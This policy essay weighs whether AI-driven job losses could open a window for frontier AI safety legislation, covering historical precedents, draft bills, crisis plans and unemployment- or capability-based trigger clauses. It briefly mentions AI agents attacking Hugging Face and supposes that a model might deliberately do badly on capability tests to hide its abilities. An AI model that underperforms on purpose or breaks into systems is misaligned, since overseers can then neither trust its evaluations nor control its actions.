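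Hall also says that Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal under pressure from Huey Long's campaign to share wealth, the Townsend movement for old-age pensions, and sit-down strikes. This pressure may explain the Social Security Act of 1935, but not the laws of spring 1933, because Long's and Townsend's movements grew later and the main sit-down strikes came in 1936 and 1937. Public anger seems to have led the government to expand an existing programme.

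Hall gives another reason for caution. The New Deal was possible partly because rich people had lost money too, but an AI boom would make the owners of AI companies richer while other people lost work. He thinks the closest parallel is the Industrial Revolution, when the political adjustment took most of a century.

### Chinese imports and votes in Congress

A more recent shock also combined growth with lost jobs. Congress gave China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, and imports from China then grew rapidly. As a result, in the American regions most exposed to these imports, low-wage workers earned less, more children grew up in poor single-parent households, and more people of working age died of drug overdoses and similar causes (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2025).

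*How legislators respond to localized economic shocks* (Feigenbaum and Hall, 2015) found that, from 1990 to 2010, House members whose districts suffered from these imports voted for more protection on trade bills. The effect was strongest among members most at risk of losing their seats. The shocks did not change how members voted on other bills. Andrew Hall also proposed the two-point threshold.

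This is some of the best evidence on how legislators respond to local job losses, and it counts against the second premise. If the same pattern held for AI, a member whose district lost office jobs to it would vote for longer notice of layoffs or limits on automation, but would not change their votes on model testing.

*From Tiananmen to outsourcing*, an article on voting in Congress about China, offers some hope. It reports that import competition encouraged members from hard-hit districts to take positions hostile to China. Both findings could be true, because a shift on China might barely change a member's overall record. If a member casts 1,000 votes on subjects other than trade and ten of them concern China, reversing her position on all ten would change that record by only 1%. If anger over trade can affect other bills about the country people blame, anger over automation could affect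 other bills about the companies people blame. But hostility to AI companies would not help members judge which safety rules were any good.

Feigenbaum and Hall also found that the shocks had no effect on whether members won re-election, whether they faced primary challengers or which party held the seat. They think members protected themselves by changing how they voted on trade. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, by contrast, reports that voters in exposed regions increasingly chose hard-line Republicans, many of whom replaced moderate Democrats. The findings are hard to reconcile, though differences in the years and measures may explain part of the gap.

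Trump did not impose broad tariffs on Chinese goods until 2018, more than 16 years after China joined the World Trade Organization, and he used a 1974 trade law to do it. A president who wanted to act against AI companies might also find it quicker to use an old law than to wait for Congress to pass a new one.

### A statistical test across countries

Economists have long suspected that governments reform only when things get bad enough. In *Do Crises Induce Reform?*, Easterly and Drazen (2001) tested this with five measures of crisis, comparing what followed extreme episodes with what followed moderately bad ones. If crises bring reform, the countries in the worst trouble should later perform better than those in moderate trouble.

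They found this pattern for two of the five measures, very high inflation and a very large gap between the official and black market exchange rates. They did not find it for large budget deficits, large trade and payments deficits, or shrinking economies. They suggest that the pattern of foreign aid may help explain the results.

A shrinking economy is the closest of the five to mass layoffs, and it showed no effect. Extreme inflation may be different because it hurts nearly everybody, has a fairly clear cause and has a remedy that most economists accept. AI layoffs would have none of these features at first. The test is only a rough guide because it measured later economic performance instead of laws, and because an AI boom that destroyed jobs would not count as a shrinking economy.

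*Do Crises Induce Reform?* (2017), a later review with the same main title, calls the idea one of the most widely accepted in political economics but says nobody fully understands how it works.

### Bills that failed and laws that people regretted

After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, supporters of gun control had almost everything Kingdon and Friedman would advise. Their proposals had existed for years, and a federal law had banned many assault weapons from 1994 to 2004. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who had led the effort to pass that law, had a new ban ready. Polls found that around nine in ten Americans supported background checks on more gun buyers.

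In April 2013, four months after the Sandy Hook school shooting, 54 senators voted for a compromise on background checks, six short of the 60 it needed, and only 40 voted for a ban on assault weapons. Opponents of gun control were well organised, and many of them voted on that issue alone. Polls show that AI regulation also has broad support but matters little to voters at election time, and the new Democratic majority in the Senate will be four votes short of 60. Congress did pass a more modest gun law in June 2022, a month after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. The proposals survived for nearly ten years, but AI safety advocates don't expect to have that long.

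States moved faster after Sandy Hook, and sometimes carelessly. New York passed a strict gun law within about a month. The law limited magazines to seven rounds, and legislators had to revise that rule because manufacturers made few magazines of that size. The law also did not clearly exempt police officers.

Preparation doesn't guarantee a good law. The House passed the Smoot–Hawley tariff to help farmers in May 1929, five months before the stock market crash. Hoover signed it in June 1930, although more than 1,000 economists had asked him not to. Other countries retaliated, and in 1934 Congress gave Roosevelt the power to negotiate lower tariffs.

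Officials can also lose powers after using them in an emergency. According to Brookings (2018), the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, stopped the Federal Reserve from lending to individual failing firms. Congress also stopped the Treasury from guaranteeing money market funds with the reserve it used in 2008. If a commerce secretary used the FRONTIER Act to suspend a model and businesses or voters resented it, a later Congress might repeal that power, even if the decision had been right.

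### Why successful cases mislead

People who write about policy windows usually start with a law and look back for the draft behind it. This can make preparation look important even when it makes no difference.

In a hypothetical set of 40 shocks, ten led to major laws. Advocates had proposals ready before 36 of the shocks, including nine of the ten that led to laws. Anybody who studied only the laws would find that 90% of them had a prepared proposal. But laws followed a quarter of the shocks with a proposal (nine of 36) and a quarter of those without one (one of four), so preparation had no effect in this example.

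Another problem with looking backwards is that a historian can find an earlier bill resembling almost any law, because members of Congress introduce more than 10,000 bills in a typical two-year term. The resemblance doesn't show that anyone used the earlier bill.

Easterly and Drazen avoided part of this bias by counting crises whether or not reform followed. A similar study of prepared proposals would list every large shock in some field, record which proposals existed the day before each one, and count how many became law. It would still have to account for groups putting most effort into writing bills they expect to pass.

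## How groups prepare: draft bills, crisis plans and trigger clauses

Before a policy window opens, an organisation that wants to use it needs a bill that names an agency to administer the law, a version short enough to open a negotiation, congressional staff who will take its calls, and a list of tasks for the first days of a crisis. A few safety groups have tried to prepare all of this. AI companies have also been writing proposals, and they have more staff to do it.

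### Writing the bill

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, wrote a complete frontier safety bill. The 2024 version, according to the group's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration to regulate risky models. Under the revised version, *Model Legislation* (2025), companies would need permits, which would depend on independent private audits. The bill also covered hardware monitoring, legal liability and emergency powers. The group published it with a two-page summary, an explanation of each section, a cost estimate and a paper giving the reasons for it.

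To draft the bill, the centre had to settle details that it could have left out of a policy paper. Congressional staff kept asking which cabinet department would run the new office, so the centre's staff had to learn how the Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments are organised. They discovered that the National Institute of Standards and Technology doesn't regulate companies and didn't want to enforce AI safety rules. They concluded that Commerce would need a new office, as Senator Mitt Romney had also proposed in December 2024. They also estimated that the bill would cost the government $60 million a year and the whole industry $1 billion a year.

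Critics said that a threshold based on computing power would go out of date. To address this, the centre proposed an office of standards that would keep updating the thresholds, and a way to correct the rules when they covered a harmless model or missed a dangerous one.

Writing definitions also takes time. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, has drafted a statute that distinguishes releasing a model's parameters for anyone to download from offering the model through a website or running it on a person's own device. Definitions like these determine whom a law covers, and they are why the AI Kill Switch Act would probably miss an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

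A group starting now could borrow much of its draft bill from state laws and bills on frontier models. These increasingly converge on requiring companies to adopt and publish safety plans, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out, and legislators may trust wording that another legislature has already passed.

A short proposal is a better way to start an emergency negotiation than a long bill, though, because a staffer can read it between meetings. The Treasury's bank rescue bill was three pages long when Congress received it, and the White House accord on AI fits on one. People who negotiate from a text mostly argue about changes to it, so whoever supplies the text has an advantage even if the final law is much longer. A one-page safety proposal might require any developer that trains a model above a stated size to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if the model gets into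 a computer system without permission. It might also let the department send inspectors and fine a developer for each day it hides an incident.

She also has to know who sent the text. If it comes from a stranger in a week when many lobbyists are sending their own, it will probably go unread. These relationships take time to build, and the Center for AI Policy needed all of 2024 to hire a team of ten.

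### Plans for the first days

A memo for an AI policy event in early 2026 compared the field to public health officials in February 2020, just before the pandemic took over politics. It urged every AI organisation to write a detailed list of tasks for the one to three crises it thinks most likely, and to update the list twice a year. The memo argued that nobody has time to think when officials are in emergency mode, so people fall back on what they already know. When its author asked colleagues what they would do in a crisis, they gave answers like flying to Washington and talking to everyone they knew there.

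The list also shows an organisation what it still has to do before a crisis. For example, if one task is to call the staff of a particular committee and nobody has met them, somebody needs to do so beforehand. The author later heard from some people that this kind of planning had been very helpful in the response to the Hugging Face attack, on a smaller scale than the memo was written for. That evidence is second-hand and comes from people who had reason to like the idea, and nobody has compared them with groups that had no plan.

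For a mass layoff, a list might start with checking what the employer said about AI and whether the jobs have already gone or will go over several years, before anyone calls the union, sends the one-page text to committee staff or speaks to a reporter. An organisation that skipped this check in November 2026 could have damaged its credibility over job cuts that Procter & Gamble plans to spread out until 2030. The memo acknowledged that declaring a crisis too early makes the next warning harder to believe, but its author thought fear of this would more often make people start too late.

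Another proposal is to write a playbook for the day after an AI disaster, such as a model releasing a virus that kills hundreds of people. It warns that governments may choose a rule that sounds strict but does harm, for example by limiting how companies deploy models while training continues at full speed. Readers disagreed about this example. One argued that limits on deployment would reduce investment and so slow training too. Another replied that they would also prevent people from seeing how weaker models behave in the world before much stronger ones arrive. Writing the playbook in advance would let safety groups debate such questions before a disaster.

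Groups also have to prepare for crises that don't fit one category. Suppose somebody releases a freely downloadable model that can hack as well as Mythos, criminals use it to lock the computers of thousands of companies, and the damage starts a recession. The public might well demand a ban on such models. The ban could be sensible, but it would not restrict the companies that train the strongest models. An organisation that had prepared a proposal only for layoffs would have nothing useful to offer.

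### Pushing now instead of waiting

Some advocates think it is a mistake to wait for a window, because the ordinary process is so slow. One estimated in May 2025 that a bill introduced that month with massive support might produce working rules by October 2027, after Congress had passed it and an agency had hired staff and written regulations. That is 29 months, nearly twice the 15 months in the timing example. In that example's starting case, a law that took 29 months would come into force 18 months after the dangerous models appeared, instead of four. Without massive support, advocates would first need perhaps three years to build it.

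They add that people learn to lobby by doing it, so a group that has spent years writing papers will be bad at persuading senators when the crisis comes. Keeping quiet doesn't avoid opposition either, since Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had 299 federal lobbyists between them in 2024 and at least one would notice a safety bill whenever it appeared. An organisation that warns of catastrophe for years without proposing a law also invites doubts about its sincerity.

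The main argument against pushing early, made by Leicht, is that a premature attempt can fail publicly and persuade legislators elsewhere that the case was weak. California's experience is the best test so far, and it mostly supports pushing early, since the state passed a narrower law a year after SB 1047 failed.

A group can push for a bill now and also prepare for a crisis. The Center for AI Policy asked Congress to pass its bill immediately, but its main strategy was to have the text ready and familiar for a crisis. The two approaches compete for staff time and call for different texts. A bill that could pass in a quiet year might only require reports, while in a crisis Congress might accept permits or a power to halt training. A group that prepares only the modest bill may get it passed in a crisis when Congress would have accepted much more.

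### What OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed

AI companies have published plans for the economic disruption they predict. Hall summarises two of them in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*. In an October 2025 paper, Anthropic suggested sovereign wealth funds, taxes on computing power, and a programme for displaced workers modelled on the one for people who lose jobs to imports. In an April 2026 paper, OpenAI proposed a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay, a public wealth fund that AI companies would help to start, and a tax on robots. Altman compared the OpenAI package to the Progressive Era and the New Deal.

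OpenAI covered frontier safety in a separate document, *A blueprint for a federal framework*. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), it appeared on 2 June, a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and in the same week that Obernolte and Trahan published their draft bill and Altman met congressional leaders. The blueprint would write the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then stop states from making their own. It would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models.

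Few advocacy groups could time a complete framework so well. The company's text also came with a condition that many safety groups dislike. The Obernolte–Trahan draft contained a similar bargain. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal frontier safety framework anyone had proposed, but harmful overall as written because it overrode so much state law. If legislators start from a company's text, safety groups will spend the window trying to remove such conditions.

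Hall doubts that AI companies can write the economic bargain in advance, for three reasons. He argues that Americans won their past social contracts through conflict, rather than being handed them by powerful interests before they had asked for anything. The companies also lack legitimacy, because they would be designing the settlement for a disruption they caused and profit from. Finally, he thinks their offers are too small. Parts of the Democratic left already want rent control and state-run grocery shops, so he expects that mass unemployment would produce demands far beyond a shorter working week and a wealth fund.

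The legitimacy argument seems strongest, and it also applies to OpenAI's safety blueprint. The conflict argument is weaker against safety organisations, which are not offering workers a settlement. Most Americans already want the government to keep AI under human control, so a group drafting a law to do that is at least responding to public demand.

Company proposals may also matter more than Hall allows. Amodei has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The revenue tax in Greg Casar's bill starts at 3% and rises from there. Casar may have arrived at 3% independently, but an industry figure was available when he was choosing a rate.

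### Joining a jobs bill to a safety rule

Advocates who want layoff news to help pass a frontier safety law need a proposal that connects the two, and the easiest connection is reporting. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require quarterly reports on AI layoffs. The Obernolte–Trahan draft, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*, would ask large developers to keep the government informed about their frontier models. A single bill could require both, on the ground that officials can't plan for AI's effects on work or security if only companies know what is happening.

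Jobs and AI safety are connected in at least one concrete way, because companies increasingly use AI to help build new AI models. The share of a developer's research and engineering done by its own models is a fact about jobs. It is also one of the most important facts about safety, because a company whose models speed up its research may produce dangerous systems sooner than outsiders expect. One question on a quarterly form would provide data on both.

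The Clarity Act might not cover frontier AI developers, though. According to National Law Review, the Labor Department would consider workforce size and overall employment impact, among other factors, when choosing which private firms to include. A laboratory with a few thousand staff could look unimportant by those measures, so a paired bill would have to name frontier developers directly.

In the long term, Hall wants an automated auditing system that uses data from government and AI companies to show the public what is happening inside the companies. He would use it first to track job losses, and then to address worries about security and child safety.

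Other links between job losses and safety rules would look opportunistic, such as citing bookkeepers' layoffs as the reason to license large training runs. A fair test is whether the safety clause would make sense to a worker who had read the whole bill. The reporting question passes this test, but a licence passes only if its sponsors give the real reason for it, which is that the same systems could become dangerous.

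FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts* reports that the Alliance for Secure AI has backed Warner and Budd's voluntary database on AI and work, as have Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Alliance's chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said that "we cannot stop there", but the next step he described was keeping the American Dream within reach, and he did not mention testing models. This is honest support for a jobs bill, but it also shows how a safety organisation can join a coalition about work, alongside the companies it wants to regulate, without getting anything for safety.

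### Rules that turn themselves on

A trigger clause takes effect automatically when a stated measure crosses a stated value. The United States has had one for unemployment benefits since 1970, so extra benefits can begin before Congress notices a recession. When a state's economy is bad enough, people who have used up their ordinary benefits can get another 13 or 20 weeks, as the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* explains.

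Ron Wyden introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act on 23 October 2026, with Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren as co-sponsors. Under the bill, unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks now, according to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. The bill would also give up to 26 more weeks of support to people who retrain after technology displaces them, and a "jobseeker's allowance" to gig workers and others whom the ordinary system leaves out.

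The 8.5% threshold is very high for a bill about AI. The national rate has reached it in only two periods this century, from March 2009 to December 2011 and from April to July 2020. From November's 4.0%, unemployment would have to rise 4.5 points, more than twice the rise that Hall thinks would cause a backlash. Amodei's forecast of 10% to 20% would trigger the clause, but the 6% that economists expect if AI progresses rapidly would not. Most job losses from AI could therefore happen without anyone getting the 52 weeks.

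Parts of Wyden's bill are older than the worry about AI. Senate Democrats had already proposed a jobseeker allowance of $250 a week in a 2023 bill (Senate Finance Committee, 2023). Wyden has offered a new reason for an existing proposal, much as Kingdon's transit advocates did for their trains. This is slight evidence for preparing early, though his bill is unlikely to pass this Congress.

Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act, from August 2026, has a sliding trigger. Large AI companies would pay the greater of 2% of the value of the tokens they process or 3% of their AI revenue. Tokens are the small units of text that models read and write. A company that processed tokens worth $10 billion and earned $8 billion from them would owe $240 million, because 3% of its revenue is more than the $200 million it would owe on its tokens. In an interview reproduced on TaxProf Blog, Casar said the bill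 taxes the higher amount so companies can't escape by redefining a token.

Those rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less, and they rise as unemployment rises. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary on a bill-tracking site, the bill uses the U-4 unemployment rate, which also counts people who have given up looking for work because they think there is none. The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would pay for jobs in areas such as housing, child care and elder care.

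Casar described the tax as increasing "if A.I. starts to cause significant job loss", but a general unemployment rate doesn't separate job losses caused by AI from other job losses. A recession that began with a bank failure would raise the tax just as much. The Treasury could also suspend the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, and mass unemployment might look like one. Companies would then have a good argument for not paying the tax when its rate was highest.

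Economists also question whether the tax would do much. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings, quoted in Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, expect an AI tax to slow adoption but achieve far less than its supporters hope. Casar wants the tax to slow job losses as well as pay for new jobs, so he might consider slower adoption a success.

Hall prefers triggers to bargains that companies write in advance. AI companies could commit to share profits and compensate workers only if measured unemployment reached a certain level, so nobody would have to act now on a forecast that may be wrong. He compares today's confidence about AI with educated people's certainty in the 1960s that a population explosion would be the defining problem of their time. He also cites Douglass North and Barry Weingast, who studied how institutions that governments build in calm periods can restrain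 them in turbulent ones.

His own objection partly applies to this plan, because somebody has to choose the threshold and the payment before the affected workers have organised. But a clause sets a minimum, and workers could demand more once it took effect. The clause would also need to be law or an enforceable contract, since a company that had just replaced many of its customers' employees might break a voluntary promise.

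### An example clause

A legislator who wants certain duties to begin when AI puts large numbers of people out of work might write a clause with two tests. First, the three-month average unemployment rate must be at least two percentage points above its lowest level in the previous 12 months. Second, employers must have blamed AI for at least 10% of the job cuts they announced in the same three months.

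The clause uses the headline unemployment rate because the government publishes it monthly and companies can't easily manipulate it. The two-point threshold comes from Hall. Averaging the rate keeps one unusual month from triggering the clause, and the U.S. Senate's *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) likewise used an average rate for its state trigger. The 10% rule is an attempt to attribute the rise to AI, using Challenger's monthly count.

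The table applies the unemployment test to past figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, as later revised.

| Three months ending | Average rate | Lowest average in previous 12 months | Rise (points) | Two-point test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2002 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 1.6 | Not met |
| December 2008 | 6.9% | 4.8% | 2.1 | Met |
| April 2020 | 7.6% | 3.6% | 4.0 | Met |
| July 2024 | 4.1% | 3.6% | 0.5 | Not met |

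A clause with only the unemployment test would have set off a false alarm about AI in April 2020, when the pandemic pushed unemployment to nearly 15%. The second test would have prevented this, since hardly any employers were blaming AI for job cuts at the time.

It would help much less now. In November 2026 employers blamed AI for 28% of announced cuts while unemployment was falling. If a financial crisis raised unemployment by two points next year and employers kept giving the same explanation, both tests would be met and the clause would take effect in a recession that AI hadn't caused. The second test is also erratic, since October's share was only about 3%. Employers could also keep the clause from taking effect by giving another reason for their cuts.

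If AI had caused the same job losses as those after 2000, at the same speed, the clause would not have triggered. American factories lost nearly three million jobs between 2000 and 2003, partly because of Chinese imports, and many of those jobs never came back. Unemployment rose 2.4 points, from 3.9% in late 2000 to 6.3% in June 2003. But it rose so slowly that the lowest rate of the previous 12 months rose too, and the gap between the two never exceeded about 1.6 points, which was too small to trigger the clause.

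A legislator could fix this by comparing the rate with its lowest point in three years instead of one. The clause would then have turned on in the first half of 2003, more than two years after the losses began. She could also lower the threshold. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed using a half-point rise, calculated in nearly the same way, as a signal to start sending people money in a recession. Her rule gave a signal in July 2024, but no recession followed. Unemployment had risen partly because more people had started looking for work. No threshold can catch slow damage without also reacting to some harmless changes.

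The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job might be a better measure than the unemployment rate, which fell in November 2026 because people left the workforce. But even that share would move little if firms mainly stopped hiring 22-year-olds. The clause also needs a rule for missing figures. The government never published an unemployment rate for October 2025 because a shutdown had stopped the survey, and a company fighting the clause in court could use such a gap.

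### Should a safety rule depend on unemployment?

Unemployment is a poor trigger for a frontier safety law. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face when unemployment was a little over 4%, so a rule that required a two-point rise would not have applied. The example clause would have taken effect in December 2008, a year after the recession started, and unemployment passed the threshold by less than a tenth of a point. AI layoffs may come a year after the models that cause them, so the total delay could be two years. The rule would also stop applying when people found work, even though the models would be as capable as before.

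A capability trigger is tied to something much closer to the danger. If a government tester found that a model could break into a well-defended network without human help, the developer might have to isolate the model, tell officials, and pass an outside audit before release. Such a trigger could have applied to Mythos in April 2026, before anyone lost a job or a computer system. Officials appear to take evidence of dangerous capabilities seriously. Bullock describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate since Anthropic announced the model, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI.

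Capability triggers can also give false alarms or miss real ones. A developer that runs no test can't trigger the rule, just as an employer that never mentions AI can't add to the layoff count. A model might do badly on a test because its developer, or the model itself, had a reason to hide its abilities. Tests also stop being reliable as models improve, and METR's already has above 16 hours. It is probably best to use two measures. Computing power, which developers know before training starts, would determine who must submit models to outside testers. The test results would then determine which further duties applied. An agency would need the power to replace an outdated test without going back to Congress.

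Such a law can still use economic measures to decide which companies are big enough to regulate, as the AI Kill Switch Act does with its revenue threshold. A revenue threshold should count all of a company's revenue, because the company's most dangerous model may be one it has not yet sold.

The main political attraction of an economic trigger is that a legislator who would reject a safety duty today might accept one that applied only if unemployment soared. But unemployment is an unreliable signal, and a duty mild enough to depend on it, such as reporting incidents, is mild enough to apply all the time. A severe duty, such as halting a training run, needs stronger justification than unemployment figures.

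An economic trigger could more reasonably force Congress to decide. Once the trigger was met, the Commerce Department might have 30 days to publish what it knew about the most capable models, and each chamber might then have to vote on a safety bill that a member had already introduced. A false alarm would lead only to one report and two votes. The votes still might not happen, because each chamber can change its own rules, and leaders who didn't want the vote could try to cancel it.
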